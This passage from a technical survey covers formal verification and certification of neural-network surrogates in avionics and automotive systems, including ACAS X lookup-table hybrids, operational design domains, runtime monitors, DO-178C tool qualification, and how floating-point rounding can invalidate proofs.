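The researchers also have a good answer to LM-04, the objective on generalisation bounds. Because of the rounding, the hybrid only receives inputs that the engineers have tested, so the gap between its error in testing and in operation is zero. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 would split this objective into a bound before training and a check afterwards. The researchers say their method satisfies the second part, but the usual bounds are still too loose for the first.

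The match with LM-12, which concerns stability, is weaker. Checking every grid point shows the advice at each one, but neighbouring points can still have opposite advice, so sensor noise could switch the advice from left to right, as it could with the original table.

The engineers would have to repeat the check for the deployed network (IMP-11) on the aircraft's computer, because slightly different arithmetic there could change the network's choice when two scores are nearly equal. This is practical, since checking all 36.5 million VCAS points would take 28 minutes at the workstation's speed and about two days on a computer a hundred times slower.

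Damour and colleagues present an assurance case with 120 elements, including claims, reasoning and evidence. Their main argument is that the table is part of an approved standard, so a system that reproduces its advice meets the same requirements. They also include an objection, which they call a defeater, that copying the table correctly may not be enough to show that the requirements are right for a system containing networks. They respond by comparing the networks' behaviour with the table's in simulated encounters.

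In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues later adapted the argument to the draft joint EUROCAE/SAE industry standard. They warn that parts of the argument may have to change to fit the final standard.

### Copying the table's mistakes

A hybrid also reproduces any bad advice in its table. Jeannin and colleagues looked for such advice in a development version of ACAS X for airliners, which advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. For each piece of advice, they worked out which positions of the other aircraft would not lead to a collision, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They then compared these safe regions with the table at all 648.6 billion grid points.

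At 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, the table's advice could lead to a collision in the model although safer advice was available. In one example, a climbing aircraft would have passed safely through the height of a descending one, but the advice "do not climb" made it level off in the other's path. The developers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing and began to improve them.

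The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because the model assumes that both aircraft fly straight and that the pilot follows the first advice indefinitely. The real system can change its advice a few seconds later, and the developers have also changed the system since the analysis. But a hybrid built from the version analyzed would have reproduced all 15 billion cases and still scored 100% for agreement with that version.

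### Exact agreement or a one-sided bound?

For collision avoidance, engineers cannot make a network conservative by shifting its answers in one direction. If the other aircraft is on the left, a strong left turn may be worse than no turn. Always choosing the strongest manoeuvre would also give pilots needless alerts, which ACAS X tries to avoid. Exact agreement is a clear requirement, and it means engineers do not have to decide which errors are harmless.

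Requiring the network to match the table is also stricter than safety requires. Climbing and descending may both avoid a collision, in which case a network that chooses differently from the table does no harm. Engineers could instead check the network against safe regions like those of Jeannin and colleagues, and store only the cases where its advice is unsafe. That might leave fewer cases to store, and the check could catch mistakes that came from the table. But the authority would have to accept the safe regions' model of how aircraft and pilots behave, whereas the table is already backed by a standard.

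Exact agreement is a poor requirement for a quantity such as braking distance. The hand-made network from the first section equals v²/10 at only four speeds between 0 and 30 m/s, so a lookup table of every disagreement would cover almost the whole range. The network never underestimates the distance, however, so it needs no table if that is all the requirement demands.

A lookup table can still help when a network underestimates in a few places. Suppose a braking network is accurate except between 14.3 and 14.6 m/s, where its answers are 10 m too low. Raising every output by 10 m would make the network safe but add 10 m of needless distance at nearly every speed. Storing a single answer of 21.4 m for that band would correct the underestimates without changing the network's other outputs, since the car needs at most 21.3 m there. Engineers would still have to prove that the network never underestimates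 at any other speed.

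## Does the verified domain contain the conditions met in operation?

A lookup table can correct a network only inside the domain D that the engineers analysed, and a proof also applies only inside D. The verifier receives D as an input, so it cannot detect that D was badly chosen.

### A missing parameter

The braking car's reference, f(v) = v²/10, assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s². On a wet road the car may manage only 2.5 m/s², which doubles the distance to v²/5. At 30 m/s it needs 180 m to stop, but the hand-made network still gives 90 m. The theorem g ≥ f remains true at every speed in D, because neither g nor f has an input for the road surface. A car travelling at 30 m/s that starts braking 90 m from an obstacle on this road hits it at 21 m/s, or 76 km/h.

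A wider speed range would not help, but the engineers could make the deceleration a second input, use v²/(2a) as the reference, and prove that the network overestimates it for every a from 2.5 to 5 m/s². The car would have to estimate its grip before it brakes, and if that estimate were too high, the network could again underestimate the braking distance. The engineers could instead keep the single input and assume that every road is wet. The network would have to output at least 180 m at 30 m/s, even on a dry road.

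Researchers sometimes leave parameters out of the ODD on purpose. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) omits the previous advice to keep the example simple, and assumes that the other aircraft flies level. These simplifications are reasonable for demonstrating a way to measure data coverage. But Katz and colleagues found that the ACAS Xu networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a proof that ignored it could miss a large influence on the output.

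### From operating conditions to input ranges

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* derives a domain step by step for pyCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system. One of its networks gives vertical advice and another gives horizontal advice. The researchers first describe the conditions for the whole system. They then drop the conditions irrelevant to a given network and convert the rest into quantities it can use. The main steps for the vertical network are as follows.

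| Operational domain of the system | ODD of the vertical network |
|---|---|
| Altitude from 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Relative altitude from −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
| Climb or descent at up to 5,000 ft per minute | The same |
| Airspeed from 0 to 600 knots | Left out, because only the horizontal network needs it |
| No adverse weather | No weather parameter |
| Position from GPS | GPS error of zero |
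| Pilot on board or remote | Reaction time of zero |

The range for relative altitude is calculated from the system's 60-second look-ahead. In that time, two aircraft can close a vertical gap of 10,000 ft if one climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 ft per minute. The horizontal network's range for distance fits the same reasoning. Two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each close 20 nautical miles in a minute, or about 122,000 ft, which is the upper limit in the network's ODD.

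Such calculations are good evidence that D is wide enough, because they depend on what aircraft can do rather than on a sample of past flights, but small mistakes are still easy to make. Two aircraft 10,050 ft apart could close to 50 ft within the minute, which is inside the 100 ft limit for a near mid-air collision. The range should extend to 10,100 ft to include every such case.

The last two rows of the table are a bigger problem. The researchers set the GPS error to zero because GPS is accurate and only uncommon events, such as solar storms, cause large errors. They set the reaction time to zero to match earlier studies. Strictly, a zero reaction time excludes every flight with a human pilot from the domain. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond while the aircraft approach each other at 10,000 ft per minute, they lose 833 ft of separation before the manoeuvre begins. The engineers would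 have to include a realistic range of delays, or show separately that the advice comes early enough.

Sensor error also affects the shape of D. Suppose the measured position of the other aircraft can be 50 ft off to one side. The measured direction to it is then wrong by 0.3° at 10,000 ft but by 2.9° at 1,000 ft. An allowance of 2.9° at every distance is simple and safe down to 1,000 ft, but ten times larger than necessary at 10,000 ft. An allowance that shrinks with distance is tighter, but then a separate range for each input is no longer enough to describe D.

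### Writing the domain down

The pyCASX researchers based their tables on ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for describing the ODD of automated vehicles. The standard sorts conditions into scenery (such as roads and structures), environment (such as weather) and dynamic elements (including other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each row of the tables includes or excludes a condition. For the network's ODD, the researchers added columns for how the values are distributed and which sensor supplies them. The car industry also has OpenODD, a machine-readable format from the standards association ASAM.

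Omitting a condition from such a table amounts to assuming that it is irrelevant, and the developers have to validate that assumption later. For example, a table for the braking car that lists only speed implies that the road surface does not matter. Reviewers can easily miss this assumption because the table has no row for road surface.

The number of rows can also differ widely between teams. EASA's research project MLEAP described the ODD of ACAS Xu with six parameters, and the pyCASX researchers used 16 for a similar function. Their extra rows include how quickly the aircraft can turn and the type of aircraft, without which the data could include helicopters. The longer list is better, but it contains the reaction time of zero, so reviewers have to question the values as well as look for missing rows.

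### The cost of impossible combinations

In these tables, any included value can occur with any other, so a plain table describes a box. For the car that may drive at 30 m/s on dry roads but only 20 m/s on wet ones, the box is a rectangle that also includes the forbidden combination of 30 m/s on a wet road. Within its limits, the car needs at most 90 m to stop on a dry road and 80 m on a wet one, but at 30 m/s on a wet road it would need 180 m.

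If the network has an input for the road surface, the extra corner mainly adds computing time, and the network can still give 90 m on a dry road. Without that input, it has to give 180 m at 30 m/s on every road. An emergency braking system that relied on this answer would brake 90 m, or 3 seconds, too early on a dry road. In that time the driver might change lanes or the obstacle might move, so the car would often brake unnecessarily.

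The engineers can avoid this by removing the forbidden corner from D. The network then has to allow for a wet road only up to 20 m/s and a dry road above that, so the required distance drops from 80 m to 40 m as the car passes 20 m/s. The monotone networks used with majoring points can't follow this drop. They would have to stay at 80 m or more until 28.3 m/s, where the dry distance reaches 80 m again, but that is still much better than 180 m.

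Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, removed combinations from the domain of a vertical collision-avoidance system. They divided relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical speed and the time to closest approach into 192,000 small boxes, and assumed that the other aircraft flies level. A collision is possible only if the altitude difference is at most

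100 + 53.3·t feet,

where t is the time left in seconds and 53.3 ft/s is the aircraft's highest vertical speed. With 6 seconds left, for example, an aircraft 420 ft above is a possible threat, but one 1,000 ft above is not. The researchers also removed every encounter in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together, the two rules removed 60.2% of the boxes.

The researchers say that the reduced domain keeps every safety-relevant combination. That may be good enough for planning tests, but it is risky for a proof. By their formula, the altitude rule alone removes only about 20% of the boxes, so most of the reduction comes from excluding encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart. Those encounters happen, and an incorrect advisory telling a climbing pilot to descend could turn one into a conflict. The altitude rule also removes common situations, since aircraft routinely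 pass with 1,000 ft of vertical separation. If D leaves them out, the network could give needless alerts there without violating anything the engineers proved.

It is safe to remove a combination that cannot occur, such as a speed the car's limiter prevents. A combination that can occur but is harmless should stay in D, perhaps with a weaker requirement. Stefani and colleagues measured how much the domain shrank but not how many needless alerts the change would prevent, so the benefit to pilots is still unclear.

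### Checking the domain against data

Stefani and colleagues also compared their domain with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 boxes, or 3.4%, with an average of about 300 rows per occupied box. Coverage of the reduced domain was lower, at 2.6%. The earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows that a large dataset can leave most of a domain empty even when only three inputs vary. The method lists the empty boxes so that engineers can simulate them next.

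A box counts as covered once it contains one example, whether or not the network gave the right advice. If the engineers have a proof for every point in D, they can still use data from real operations to find conditions they left out of D.

The MLEAP project looked for tools that could judge whether data are complete. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out for EASA over two years, trying methods on ACAS Xu, photographs of aircraft damage and recordings of air traffic controllers. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024) identifies more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the tools the consortium tested could isolate even a few of them. The consortium found many of the methods useful for organising an assessment, but all of them needed careful expert analysis. The methods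 gave no helpful results for the speech recordings.

Engineers can also build the domain from data in the first place. The simplest way is to draw the smallest convex shape around all the recorded conditions. For the car with different limits on wet and dry roads, records of 20 m/s in the wet and 30 m/s on a dry road would also bring in 25 m/s on a half-wet road, whether or not the car may drive that fast there. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a shape that follows the data more closely. Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that condition and falls smoothly towards zero around it. The combined score is

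α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))·(1 − α₂(x))·…·(1 − α_N(x)),

and x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. If a condition that is known to be outside scores too high, the method narrows the nearby curves until it no longer does.

This makes the domain tighter but can leave out real conditions. The developers set the threshold by deciding what share of operating conditions they are willing to exclude. If they exclude 1 in 1,000, the domain is not an over-approximation, and something else has to handle the excluded conditions. The domain could also miss a rare condition that never appeared in the data. For a one-sided guarantee, ranges based on physical limits are safer, and recorded data can be used to check them.

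### Why cameras are harder

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes an ODD for a network that finds the runway in camera images. It sets ranges for six numbers that give the aircraft's position and tilt, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. It also requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and no fog or rain. There is no formula for which images meet those conditions.

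The engineers need a domain D that is large enough to include real landings and small enough for a requirement to make sense. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. If D were the box that allows every possible value for every pixel, it would contain all runway images. But almost everything in it would be random noise with no runway, and the engineers could not say what the right answer would be for those images.

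Most verification work on images, like the contest problems, allows only small perturbations of a single image. The MLEAP Consortium likewise found that most verifiable properties are local, except in some cases with few inputs. Such a proof leaves out nearly every other view of the same runway. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, turning the aircraft by one degree shifts the image by about 17 pixels, which can change a pixel from dark tarmac to white paint.

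A geometric model instead calculates the image from the aircraft's position. In a simple camera model, a runway of width w at distance d appears

F·w/d

pixels wide, where F is the focal length in pixels. With F = 1,000, a runway 45 m wide appears 8 pixels wide from 3 nautical miles away and 24 pixels wide from 1 nautical mile. The domain is now a box in six numbers, which a verifier can divide into smaller boxes. But a simple geometric model draws a clean runway on a plain background, so a proof based on it leaves out tyre marks, shadows, haze and dirt on the lens.

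If the network measured the 24-pixel runway as 22 pixels wide, it would place the aircraft about 170 m too far away. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that errors of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. Their network had a median error of 1.9 pixels on test images. The mean was higher, at 4.4 pixels, because the network did much worse on some images, such as those where something hid part of the runway.

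Engineers can add realism with a generative model, a network trained to produce lifelike images from a short list of numbers. Some numbers set the aircraft's position and others control details such as lighting. The engineers connect the generator to the landing network and verify the two together over ranges of these numbers. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If its training images contained no snow, it probably cannot produce a snowy runway. The engineers also need evidence that real cameras produce images similar to the generator's.

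Valentin and colleagues trained a network on images from a flight simulator and three sources based on satellite imagery, then looked for internal features that were common in some sources but rare in others. These features made up about 18% of what the network relied on, and they tended to reflect colours and textures instead of the runway's shape. This suggests that such a network could behave differently with a real camera, even from a position that the engineers had covered in simulation.

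### Monitors for leaving the domain

When a component has only a few numerical inputs, a monitor can check that each value is within its range and that the values satisfy any formula linking them. If the sensors are accurate, this check always correctly determines whether an input lies in D. Statistical guarantees are harder to monitor because they also depend on how often each condition occurs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes inputs following the distribution identified during development as an essential prerequisite for performance on new data. A single speed reading of 35 m/s shows that a car has left a domain that ends at 30 m/s, but it takes data from many journeys to show that wet roads have become more common.

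Camera images have no simple ranges to check. Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on a small runway-detection network:

- The first uses other sensors to check whether the aircraft's position and tilt are within the ODD.
- The second checks whether the image's brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail are unusual compared with the training images.
- The third checks whether values inside the network look like those from its correct detections.

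The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway. The shares below are derived from these results.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
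| Position and tilt | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The first two monitors do little better than rejecting images at random, which would reject equal shares of wrong and correct answers. Together, the three monitors reject 41% of the images, but the error rate among the rest falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the ODD even when the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories. Still, they conclude that the monitors raise too many false alarms for safety-critical use.

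The monitor based on image statistics detected damaged images better, but mostly because it rejected nearly everything. In heavy artificial fog, it rejected 96% of the network's wrong answers and 94% of its correct ones. Other damage was harder to detect, and with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the second and third monitors together caught only 29% of the errors.

Valentin and colleagues report a much better score for a monitor that checks for 34 features inside their landing network. Given one image with a runway and one without, the monitor scores the image with the runway higher 96% of the time. This test is easier because all four runway corners were out of view in every image the monitor was supposed to reject. The result does not show whether the monitor would detect that the network had badly misjudged a runway's position.

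A monitor that is itself a trained network also needs assurance. Christensen and colleagues exclude such monitors from their work on building domains from data because a learned detector would need its own ODD.

### What happens after an alarm

When the monitor fires, the system should stop using the network's answer, so it needs a fallback. A landing system could switch to satellite navigation and the airport's landing beam, or the crew could break off the approach and try again. The system can easily do without a single image if the next one is usable, but fog can spoil every image for several minutes. False alarms also matter, because if the monitors reject two images in five, the crew may spend much of the approach without the system's help or learn to ignore its warnings.

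The backup has to be safe in the conditions that set off the alarm. The braking car's backup always gives 90 m, which is not safe if the alarm goes off because the road is wet. A backup for wet roads would have to give 180 m.

The alarm must also come early enough. If a car reaches a wet road at 30 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², it takes 4 seconds and 100 m to slow to its permitted 20 m/s. Until then it is outside its approved domain, even if the monitor detects the water immediately. The car therefore has to recognise a wet road at least 100 m ahead, or drive more slowly whenever rain is likely. If it can do neither, D has to include driving at 30 m/s in the wet.

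Conditions can also change after approval. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. Operators could start by recording every alarm and the inputs that caused it, to help engineers see where D needs to be extended.

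## How does formal evidence fit into existing assurance processes?

A manufacturer that has proved its surrogate never underestimates must still fit that proof into development processes designed for conventional software before the aircraft can be certified. Most of the evidence in those processes comes from reviews and tests. Manufacturers can use proofs under certain conditions, but some of the other requirements make little sense for a neural network.

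### The established chain in aviation

Engineers first apply ARP4754B to the development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A to the safety assessment that sets each function's assurance level. They then follow DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by aircraft manufacturers and suppliers with the FAA and NASA, notes that such processes require engineers to specify behaviour explicitly and be able to trace it to the design itself, such as the source code.

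Suppose a conventional program on an aircraft calculated stopping distance using the formula v²/10 from the braking-car example. A high-level requirement specifies what the program must achieve, such as a distance correct to within 1 cm. Low-level requirements give the steps, such as squaring the speed and dividing by 10. A programmer writes source code for each step, and a compiler translates it into executable object code, the instructions that the processor runs. Reviewers should be able to trace every line of code back to a requirement, and every requirement forward to code and tests.

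Engineers also check whether they have tested enough. Every requirement needs tests, and at level C those tests must together run every statement in the code. Levels B and A add stricter rules for the program's decisions. If no test reaches a branch, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch has no purpose.

### Where a network breaks the chain

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) treats a trained network as a set of low-level requirements, because it is a formula that a programmer can turn directly into code. But nobody can trace the network's individual weights to the high-level requirements.

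Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network but provides very little evidence about its behavior, because the program that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and every input executes the same lines. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage.

The hand-made braking network, g(v) = v + 2·max(0, v − 10) + 2·max(0, v − 20), shows how a test can run every line of code and still miss wrong weights. Suppose the two weights that multiply the max terms were mistakenly set to 0 instead of 2. At 5 m/s both max terms are zero, so the network still gives 5 m and passes, since the car needs only 2.5 m to stop. If the processor computes max(0, ·) in one instruction, this single test runs every line of code. At 30 m/s the same faulty network gives 30 m when the car needs 90 m.

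Level D software avoids these difficulties because DO-178C omits its objectives on low-level requirements and code structure at that level. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can meet all the remaining objectives for a level D network with standard methods. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace has agreed on a means of compliance with the FAA for its level D cruise-altitude network, in an approved issue paper. The difficulties return from level C upwards, where the omitted objectives apply. A network built directly into a chip faces the same difficulties under DO-254.

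### What a proof may replace

DO-178C has a supplement for proofs, DO-333, which is RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011). Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, describe the draft. It sets three conditions for using a formal method as evidence:

- The notation has a precise, mathematically defined meaning.
- The method is sound.
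- Engineers describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis.

A network meets the condition on notation more easily than most software does, because it is already a formula. The condition on assumptions is harder to meet. For the braking network, the assumptions include the speed range, the properties of the reference function and, usually, exact arithmetic.

Engineers also have to show that the formal statement is at least as strict as the written requirement. If the written requirement covers all weather and the formal one assumes a dry road, the proof doesn't show that the network meets the written requirement. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) adds that formal requirements should be realisable, meaning that an acceptable output exists for every possible input. Suppose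 a braking network's output must be at least v²/10 metres, where v is the speed in m/s, and at most 80 m. The network can meet both requirements at 20 m/s, but not at 30 m/s, where the output would have to be at least 90 m. Engineers can find this conflict before training the network.

Under these conditions, a proof can replace reviews and analyses of requirements, design and source code, and some tests of the executable code. Brown and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests generally cannot verify a requirement containing "always" or "never", but a proof may. "The output is never below the reference" is one such requirement. They still expect testing to be mandatory and the main way to verify the executable code.

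A proof about source code applies to the executable code only if the compiler has preserved the proven property, which engineers have to verify separately. This is already practical for conventional programs. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, developers have discussed a detailed process with the FAA and EASA for replacing certain tests with proofs in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that a proof about executable code changes how engineers show that their verification was thorough enough, but not the requirements the code must satisfy.

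Instead of measuring code coverage, they show four things, which apply to a network as follows:

- The proof covers every case of each requirement, and engineers have verified its assumptions.
- The requirements are complete. "Never below f" is not enough, because a network that always answers 90 m satisfies it, so engineers need an upper limit as well.
- The output depends only on the inputs that should affect it.
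- The program has no unexplained dead code. In a network, the equivalent is a neuron such as max(0, v − 40), which never switches on between 0 and 30 m/s. Code coverage misses it because its code runs on every input, but interval bounds reveal it immediately.

A proof also restores some of the lost traceability. Under the draft, engineers can trace a requirement down to the design by proving that the design satisfies it. The proof that g ≥ f does this for the network as a whole. To trace the design back up to the requirement, they would have to show that each part of the design is necessary. This is easy for the hand-made network, since removing 2·max(0, v − 10) makes the network underestimate f. But in a network with 50,000 weights, most single weights can probably change a little without violating the requirement.

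### Tools that need qualification

Nobody checks a sizeable network proof by hand, so the evidence depends on software. DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its job. The basic rule, according to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, is that a tool needs qualification when it automates, eliminates or reduces a process and nobody verifies its output.

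How rigorously a tool must be qualified depends on the damage it could do if it were faulty. The table follows one by Cofer in *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*. Tool qualification level (TQL) 1 is the most demanding.

| What a faulty tool could do | Software at level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL 1 | TQL 2 | TQL 3 | TQL 4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies skipping other work | TQL 4 | TQL 4 | TQL 5 | TQL 5 |
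| Only miss an error | TQL 5 | TQL 5 | TQL 5 | TQL 5 |

A training program produces the weights used in flight, so it belongs in the row for tools that could introduce an error. Qualifying one at TQL 1 would be a huge task because training normally relies on large general-purpose software libraries. But if engineers prove that the finished network satisfies g ≥ f, they have verified the training program's output for that property, and a bug in training cannot make the inequality false. EASA takes a similar view. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it requires applicants to qualify the training environment only if they claim certification credit for it.

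A verifier can fail to detect an error but can't introduce one into the software, so it needs TQL 5 if the proof replaces only the check that the verifier automates. If the applicant also uses the proof to justify skipping robustness tests, the verifier needs TQL 4 for software at level A or B. Qualification matters here because several verifiers, including the winner, gave wrong answers in the 2026 contest.

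### Checking the proof instead of the prover

NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that formal tools have rarely undergone qualification. Between 2014 and 2016, the avionics company Rockwell Collins carried out a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a model checker (a program that explores all the behaviours of a design). The resulting report, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), also investigates an alternative in which the model checker writes out its proof as a certificate and a separate, much simpler program checks it. The applicant then qualifies that simpler program instead of the model checker.

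The coarser braking network from the section on verifiers, g(v) = 1.5·max(0, v) + 3·max(0, v − 15), shows why it helps to have a separate program check a verifier's proof. After an engineer added 0.5 m to the network's output, a verifier proved that it never underestimates the braking distance by dividing the speed range into 42 cells of different widths. The certificate could be a list of those cells. The checker has to confirm that they cover every speed from 0 to 30 m/s without a gap, and that in each cell the raised output at the lower end is at least v²/10 at the upper end. A programmer could write this checker in a few dozen lines, using exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cells, so a mistake in choosing them can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

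The drawback is that the verifier has to produce a new certificate for every claim, and certificates can be long. One proof described earlier used 3.5 million boxes, so its certificate would need at least as many entries. Certificates from exact solvers also have to include a justification for each case the solver ruled out. Majoring points avoid much of this because their final check is already simple, with one comparison per point.

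### Formal methods and tools in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 grades its methods for each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. For verifying software units, it recommends formal verification at ASIL C and D and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. It highly recommends requirements-based tests at every level, so a carmaker would find it hard to justify relying on a proof without tests. It also calls for structural coverage of the code, which is as uninformative for a neural network in a car as for one in an aircraft.

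Under the standard, a tool confidence level from 1 to 3 depends on whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and on how likely the developer is to notice. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. For a tool at level 3 in an ASIL D project, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

A certificate checker therefore helps carmakers too. If a verifier works alone and nobody would notice a false proof, it belongs at level 3. If an independent checker would almost certainly catch the false proof, the verifier can be at level 1, but the developer must then be able to rely on the checker.

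### The network proved and the network flown

Most verifiers assume that a network's arithmetic is exact. An on-board computer normally uses floating-point numbers, which hold a fixed number of digits, and rounds after each operation. With 32-bit numbers, rounding changes the hand-made network's answer by no more than a few millionths of a metre, so a millimetre of extra margin more than covers the error.

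Rounding causes much larger errors when a network's intermediate values are large. Suppose a network adds one billion to its result and subtracts it again in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near one billion are 64 apart. At 15 m/s, the hand-made network's 25 m is lost when the computer adds it to a billion, and the final answer is 0 m, although the car needs 22.5 m. On a workstation with 64-bit numbers, the same network returns 25 m to within a millionth of a metre. The 32-bit computer also gives the correct answer if the compiler rearranges the sum so that the two billions cancel first.

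In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic and still give wrong results for the deployed one. They also built networks that detect the arithmetic precision or the order of additions and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks. An aircraft maker that trains its own network has little reason to fear such sabotage, but order and precision also matter for ordinary networks. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order on each run. Engineers can make the analysis much easier by fixing the order of operations.

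Rounding is only part of the gap, since engineers may also rewrite the network in another programming language before installing it in the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues say they cannot confirm the deployed network's fidelity from individual hardware or software items alone, and must assess it once the network is part of the wider system.

### How rounding can defeat a verified property

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate proofs in practice. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to check that small changes to an image never change how a classifier labels it.

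Researchers took an image for which a verifier had proved that small changes could not alter a network's classification, and dimmed it until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to help find the altered image that came closest to changing the result. They made random changes to this image, of up to two ten-millionths of the full brightness range, to look for a version that rounding errors would cause the network to misclassify. They tried 32 images from each of two standard collections on five ways of running the networks, and found an image that contradicted the proof in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method, which has larger rounding errors, failed in half of its 64 cases, and the best method failed in eight.

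Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for images on the edge of failure, so 82 in 320 is not the failure rate for ordinary images. But a tight one-sided surrogate is designed to be on the edge of failure wherever it touches the reference.

They warn against fixing the problem with an arbitrary margin, such as proving a property for changes up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the margin is large enough. They propose either bounding the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed program, or restricting the network to values that a computer can handle exactly. The hand-made braking network could work in whole tenths. A speed of 30 m/s becomes 300, and the output is 300 + 400 + 200 = 900, or 90 m, with no rounding inside the network. If the car rounds each measured speed up to the next tenth, only 301 inputs remain, and engineers can test them all.

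### Bounding the rounding error

A later paper, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), examined when rounding matters in practice for a method that multiplies a network's greatest rate of change by the size of the allowed input change. On three normally trained image networks, false results appeared only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none appeared at the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3.

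Murray then sabotaged a network that recognises handwritten digits, adding a million to each neuron in one layer and cancelling it in the next. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so accuracy tests would not have revealed the sabotage. A checker that assumed exact arithmetic still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the real network classified differently.

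The remedy is to calculate the most that rounding can change the outputs anywhere in the analysed region, and to require that much extra margin. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof, but the separate software that applies it has no such proof. Engineers could treat a surrogate the same way. If rounding can lower its output by at most ε anywhere in D, adding slightly more than ε restores the overestimate. The small excess allows for rounding in the addition itself. Murray's theory does not cover smooth functions such as tanh, which Gauffriau and colleagues use in their monotone networks.

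Rounding is simpler to handle in monotone networks because it never reverses the order of two numbers. A network with no negative weights therefore stays non-decreasing in floating-point arithmetic, as long as the order of operations is fixed and the code for its activation functions is also non-decreasing. The activation condition holds for max(0, ·), but engineers would have to check it for a tanh routine. They can then run the network on the type of computer used in the aircraft and compare its output with the target at every majoring point. If every point passes, the guarantee covers the deployed program, including its rounding.

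### One claim from hazard to monitor

Suppose an applicant has proved that an aircraft's braking-distance network g never underestimates the reference f on D. The table shows that claim at each step of the chain.

| Link | What engineers must show | Main evidence | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | How severe an underestimate could be | Safety assessment under ARP4761A | No |
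| Requirement | "Never below f on D" is strict enough for that hazard | Expert review | No |
| Reference | How far f can fall short of the real distance | Measurements on aircraft | No |
| Domain | D contains every operating condition, or a monitor detects the others | Physical limits and operating data | No |
| Network | g ≥ f at every point of D | Proof | Yes |
| Tool | The verifier has not reported a false proof | Qualification or a checked certificate | No |
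| Implementation | How far the on-board program can fall below g | Rounding analysis and tests on the target computer | Only if the proof models that program |
| Hardware | Faults do not corrupt the weights or the result unnoticed | Hardware assurance under DO-254 | No |
| Monitor | The alarm comes in time and the backup is safe | Analysis and tests of the monitor | No |

Several of these links contribute a margin. In the car example, suppose the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the reference can fall 5 m short of the real stopping distance, and rounding can lower the output by 1 cm. The car should then display

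g(measured speed + 0.5) + 5 + 0.01 metres.

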